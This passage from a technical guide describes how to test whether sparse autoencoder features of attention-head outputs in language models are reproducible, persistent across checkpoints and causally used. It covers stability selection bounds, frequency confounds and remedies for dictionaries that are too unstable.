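A reproducible ranking of heads may still predict their causal effects poorly. Liu and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how much this improved CLIP's accuracy on images with misleading text. The ranking's correlation with this improvement was 0.71 for ViT-B/16 and 0.40 for the larger ViT-H/14. A simpler ranking based on gradients, which needed no dictionary, did about as well, at 0.65 and 0.40. Using dictionaries of all heads together, with each feature assigned to its strongest head, lowered the correlations to 0.49 and 0.12. However, a second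 score, based on how strongly text in the image drives each feature, did about equally well with both kinds of dictionary.

For language models, we can test head attribution feature by feature, using the refits we already have. For each anchor feature, we compute the head shares of its match in every refit and check whether the same head has the largest share. That head can change even when the two features point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the anchor has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in heads A and B, and its match has slices of length 0.6 and 0.8 that point the same way within each head. The cosine similarity between the two features is 0.96, far above the usual threshold of 0.7, but the largest share has moved from A to B. We should then report that the feature reappears and uses both heads, without naming either as its main source.

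## Combining the tests: a worked selection

Some tests can be interpreted only after others, which determines most of the order of work. A feature's absence from an earlier model checkpoint is evidence about the transformer only if the feature appears reliably in refits at a single checkpoint. Refits are informative only if the dictionaries have finished training.

### The order of work

1. Fix the site, dictionary size and sparsity. One run per setting is usually enough, and any later change means repeating every refit.
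2. Confirm that the dictionary has finished training by comparing a pair of runs with a pair trained for twice as long. Unfinished training makes good features look unstable.
3. Fit the anchor and at least ten refits, with new random weights and new documents each time.
4. Put a random baseline through the same procedure, with thresholds chosen before seeing any results.
5. Fit several dictionaries at each of a few model checkpoints.
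6. Measure spread across heads. This takes little compute, but averaging the matched directions from the refits first removes some of the noise.
7. Check on held-out documents whether the model uses the features. Ablation needs separate runs of the model for every feature, so it comes last.

Step 5 takes the same amount of compute however few features remain, because each new dictionary has to describe the whole layer. It comes after the refits so that a researcher can stop before running it if almost no features reappear.

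The held-out documents in step 7 should play no part in fitting the dictionaries or choosing the features. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, ran a check of this kind on small networks that solve physics equations. They correlated features with physical quantities on held-out data, and shuffled those quantities 500 times to see how strong a correlation could arise by chance. They then subtracted a feature's contribution from the network's original hidden state and compared the effect with that of subtracting matched random features. However, their held-out points came from the same grid as the training points, so most had close neighbours in the training data. Holding out random tokens has the same weakness, so it is better to hold out whole documents.

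### Choosing a dictionary and choosing features

The first two steps are for choosing a recipe for training dictionaries, and the later ones are for choosing features within one dictionary. Two or three runs are enough to compare recipes, because the comparison can rely on averages such as explained variance, the number of live features and PW-MCC. Choosing individual features takes at least ten runs.

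The recipe with the highest percentage of reproducible features doesn't always produce the most of them. Suppose recipe A produces 3,500 active features, of which 54% are reproducible, and recipe B produces 1,500, of which 80% are. A then has about 1,900 reproducible features and B has 1,200. If the aim is to describe as much of the layer as possible, it is fairer to compare how much variance each dictionary explains using only its reproducible features.

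The refits used to choose a recipe shouldn't also be used to estimate its stability, because the recipe whose runs agree best will lead partly by luck. Fresh refits of the chosen recipe avoid this.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher fits a dictionary of 4,096 features to the concatenated head outputs of a 12-head layer and runs the tests on it.

| Stage | Features left |
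|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 4,096 |
| Active on held-out text | 3,500 |
| Reappearing in at least 9 of 10 refits | 1,900 |
| Also persisting across late model checkpoints | 1,300 |

For the baseline, the researcher repeats the procedure on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the head outputs. Only 5 features reappear in at least 9 of 10 refits in this baseline, so covariance and SAE training can explain almost none of the 1,900. This doesn't show that the attention layer learned the other 1,895, because many more than 5 might reappear in the stricter control, which keeps the trained attention weights and randomises the value matrices.

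For the next test, the researcher fits five dictionaries at each of two model checkpoints, after 80% and 90% of the transformer's training. A feature persists if it has a match in at least four of the five dictionaries at both checkpoints. This test removes 600 of the 1,900 features, and refit noise explains only a small part of the loss. If every feature had a 95% chance of a match in each dictionary, about 85 would fail even if the transformer had stopped changing. The rest of the 600 may have formed late, changed their meaning or been too rare to match well. All 600 are still reproducible features of the final model, so the researcher keeps them on a separate list.

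The 1,300 persistent features fall into three groups by spread:

- 800 are concentrated in one head.
- 400 are shared by a few heads.
- 100 are spread almost as evenly as a random direction.

The example has needed 32 dictionaries so far: 11 at the final checkpoint, 11 for the random vectors and 10 at the earlier checkpoints. The ablations are additional work. If the researcher ablated all 1,300 features and used the usual 5% significance level, about 65 would seem to matter even if the model used none of them. It is better to choose in advance a short list of features relevant to the question, or to correct for the number of tests.

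### Spread as a filter or as a label

For the three groups, the researcher can either use spread as a filter and keep only the 800 features in one head, or use it as a label, keeping all 1,300 and recording which heads each one uses.

A filter makes sense when the question is about particular heads. To explain what head 7 does or predict the effect of ablating it, a researcher needs features that belong mostly to head 7. A feature that draws on several heads can't be explained from one attention pattern, so it takes more work to interpret. The filter also removes directions spread evenly across heads, which may be noise.

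The filter would discard sensible features that draw on two heads, such as the "you" induction unit. The number of features that pass also depends on the formula for head shares. Filtering can also make later conclusions circular. If a researcher keeps only one-head features, a finding that heads work separately would be a result of the selection rule.

Labels are therefore the better default. Even the 100 widely spread features passed the refit and checkpoint tests, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. They may reflect a signal that many heads share, or a high-variance direction that every dictionary finds. Comparing each feature with the covariance baseline for its direction, and ablating its heads separately and together, can help distinguish these two explanations.

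### How activation frequency drives several tests

Frequent features have an advantage in most of these tests. *Position* (2025), an earlier version of Song and colleagues' paper, reports this advantage in the refit test across many types of SAE. Frequent features also supply more examples for matching firing patterns across checkpoints, and their decoder directions are usually less noisy, so those directions may look less spread out. Ablating frequent features tends to raise the average loss more because they affect more tokens.

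Tests can agree only because frequent features are more likely to pass all of them. Suppose half of the 3,500 active features are frequent and half are rare. A frequent feature has an 80% chance of passing the refit test and the same chance of passing the checkpoint test, while a rare feature has a 30% chance of passing each. Within each half, the results of the two tests are independent.

| | Frequent | Rare | All |
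|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 1,750 | 1,750 | 3,500 |
| Pass the refit test | 1,400 | 525 | 1,925 |
| Pass both tests | 1,120 | 158 | 1,278 |

Of the features that pass the refit test, 66% also pass the checkpoint test, compared with 41% of those that fail the refit test. The whole difference comes from frequency, though it makes reproducible features seem more persistent. The totals are also close to the 1,900 and 1,300 in the invented example, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether the second test added anything.

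A frequency-matched comparison removes this effect. We group active features whose frequencies differ by at most a factor of two, then compare features only within each group. If reproducible features still persist more often than the others in their group, frequency alone doesn't explain the link between reproducibility and persistence. For ablations, we can choose control features that fire about as often as the ablated ones, or divide the total rise in loss by the number of times the feature fires. Gerasimov and colleagues used a rougher correction, masking four unstable features for every stable one.

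*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same principle to predicting which features will reappear. It reports how much its predictors improve on a baseline of activation frequency alone, which is a sensible standard for any new stability score.

Frequency matching shouldn't relax the stability standard for rare features. A rare feature that reappears in only 3 of 10 refits is hard to reproduce, even if features of similar frequency average 2 of 10. But the dictionary may have had too little capacity or too few examples to learn it reliably, so it is better labeled "undecided" than "rejected". Fitting a dictionary to texts in which the pattern is common could settle the question.

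### Stability selection and its error bound

Keeping features that reappear in 9 of 10 refits resembles stability selection, an older statistical method for finding which of many variables help predict an outcome (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008, *Stability Selection*). A standard tool for this is the Lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, but the variables it selects can change with small changes in the data. Stability selection runs the Lasso on many random halves of the data, typically about 100, and keeps the variables selected in at least a set share of the runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest setting this share between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the choice within this range makes little difference.

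One test of stability selection used the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium to predict vitamin production. The values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so those genes could no longer predict anything. The Lasso with its usual tuning selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

The method also comes with a limit on the expected number of false selections $V$. If there are $p$ variables, each run selects $q$ of them on average, and the threshold is $\pi$, then

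$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\,\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 variables, 28 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $28^2 / (0.8 \times 1{,}000) = 0.98$, or about one false selection.

In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) repeatedly split the data into two halves and run the selection on each half. A variable selected in at least 90% of all the halves must have been selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. If a useless variable has a 2.8% chance of being selected in one half, its chance of being selected in both is $0.028^2$, or about 0.08%. Since it is selected in both halves of only 0.08% of splits on average, the probability that it reaches 80% is at most $0.00078/0.8 \approx 0.001$. With 1,000 such variables, we expect at most about one false selection.

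This argument requires every useless variable to be equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann make a slightly stronger assumption called exchangeability, meaning that swapping the useless variables wouldn't change the probability of any selection. They also assume that a single run does no worse than random guessing. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that the derivation also requires each subsample to contain half the data.

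Learned features break these conditions in several ways:

- Genes are a fixed list, but each dictionary makes its own list of features. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) points out that we have to align features between runs before we can count selections.
- There is no agreed set of useless features. A feature can reappear every time because of the training procedure and still be irrelevant to the model.
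- Rare features are less likely to reappear than frequent ones, so they are not exchangeable.
- The two halves have to be independent. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) states the conditions for its own bound, including independent observations, fresh randomness for each half and a selection that uses only the data in that half. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, and an anchor fitted to all the documents brings the other half's data into every match.

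Even if we ignore these problems, the bound is useless here. It works when each run selects a small share of the variables, but a typical refit matches most of a good dictionary. Suppose refits in the invented example match an average of 2,450 of the 3,500 active features. The bound is then $2{,}450^2/(0.8 \times 3{,}500) \approx 2{,}140$ false selections, which is more than the 1,900 features that passed.

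Shah and Samworth's result is more suitable because it doesn't assume exchangeability. It limits how many variables with a low selection probability are selected, without identifying which variables are useless. With 1,000 variables, 50 selected per run and a threshold of 0.6, their method selects on average at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single run would.

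We can use this idea for dictionaries if we fit the anchor to separate documents and then treat its features as a fixed list. Since text is plentiful, we can also give every refit its own documents and random start. The ten results for a feature are then independent, so we can directly calculate its chance of passing.

| True reappearance rate | Chance of a match in at least 9 of 10 refits |
|---|---|
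| 0.3 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 91% |

The 9-of-10 rule therefore rejects nearly all features that appear in half of dictionaries or fewer, but it is less effective against those that appear in 70% or 80%. The rule can control only false claims that a feature is reproducible, not false claims that it is real.

*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that stability selection can also miss important variables when they come in highly correlated groups. If two variables carry the same information and each run picks one at random, each is selected in about half the runs and neither passes the threshold. Split features can be missed in the same way. One solution, mentioned by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, is to count how often a run selects at least one member of a group.

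### When too little passes

If only a few hundred of the 3,500 active features had reappeared, the first thing to try would be a smaller dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an extreme case in which five dictionaries of just 15 features, fitted to sentence-level activations of the language model ORZ-7B, shared 93% of their features on average, or 14 of 15. But 15 features give only a coarse set of categories. An attention layer probably needs many more, so the aim is to find the largest dictionary that is still acceptably reproducible.

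#### Pooling features from several refits

Another option is to build a dictionary from the features that reappear, which makes use of refits that already exist. Gerasimov and colleagues built theirs for GPT-2's residual stream in four steps:

1. They collected the features of several independently trained SAEs and removed near-duplicates.
2. They estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared in those SAEs.
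3. They used the 16,384 features with the highest rates to start a new SAE.
4. They trained it briefly.

Even with four source SAEs, most features selected in step 3 had high reappearance rates. Selections from more sources contained fewer unstable features. Starting from the features with the lowest reappearance rates was worse than starting from random directions.

Explained variance and benchmark scores changed little. The pooled dictionary scored higher than an ordinary one on sparse probing (0.67 vs. 0.66) and automatic interpretability (0.85 vs. 0.82), but slightly lower on two tests of causal edits (0.26 vs. 0.27 and 0.09 vs. 0.11).

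Training the source SAEs takes the most compute, with each trained on a billion tokens in this study. The pooled dictionary also needs a new test against refits that contributed nothing to the pool. Its final training makes some features less reproducible, and some features will have high reappearance rates by luck because the rates are measured on the same SAEs that the features came from.

#### Penalising large weights

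In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so in effect the penalty acted only on the encoder. On the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the share of live features that matched across seeds under a strict rule rose from less than 2% to about 35%.

The penalty raised the number of reproducible features far less than their share. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, it cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. Of those, 35%, or about 600, were reproducible, compared with up to 330 without the penalty. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the dictionary being smaller, but they didn't run the obvious test of comparing the penalised dictionary with an unpenalised one of about 1,700 features.

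They also measured steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but these rates count only features with a valid automatic explanation. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. If we count the features without an explanation as failures, the penalised dictionary's success rate is 8%, so the improvement could be much smaller than it looks.

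#### Consistent sparse coding

An SAE's encoder estimates all the activations in a single step, and its errors affect how the decoder learns. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) removes the encoder. For each input, the method searches for the sparse set of activations that best reconstructs it with the current dictionary. It then re-estimates the chosen activations without the L1 penalty, which makes them too small, and updates the dictionary. An extra penalty discourages features that fire together from pointing in similar directions.

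The evaluation compared the method with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The method's decoder agreement between runs averaged 0.84, which is 1.9% higher than the best competitor and 17.6% higher than the average of all six, some of which were weak. Its agreement between activations was 13.3% higher than the best competitor's. In sparse probing, the method was sometimes the best and sometimes slightly behind.

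Choosing a dictionary by decoder agreement alone can select the worse one, because agreement can be higher even when many features are duplicated. In the ablations on Pythia-160M, removing the penalty on similar features raised agreement from 0.81 to 0.84, but about 3,200 of the dictionary's 12,288 features were duplicated. With the penalty, none were.

On synthetic data, the method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, and the dictionaries that agreed most between runs were usually closest to the truth. However, the data were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes. Searching for each input's activations also increases the compute needed for training, and Choi and colleagues tested only small models.

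These three remedies were not developed on attention head outputs, so their benefits there are uncertain. Pooling is the natural next step after trying a smaller dictionary, because the refits are already available. Weight penalties are easy to add, but they are justified only if the resulting dictionary beats an unpenalised one with the same number of live features. Consistent sparse coding is worth its extra compute mainly when the analysis depends on when features fire, because its gains over the best SAE were largest there.

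### What to report

- The site, dictionary size, sparsity, type of SAE and amount of training data, and how many other settings the researcher tried.
- The number of refits, whether they used new weights and new documents, and how similar they were before training.
- The matching rule and threshold, with the counts at a slightly lower and a slightly higher threshold.
- The number of features left after each test, by activation frequency, next to the number that pass in the baseline.
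- The model checkpoints, and the match rate between refits at the same checkpoint.
- The formula for head shares, and whether spread served as a filter or a label.
- The explained variance of the selected features alone, for the layer and for each head.
- The effects of ablation on held-out documents, with frequency-matched controls.
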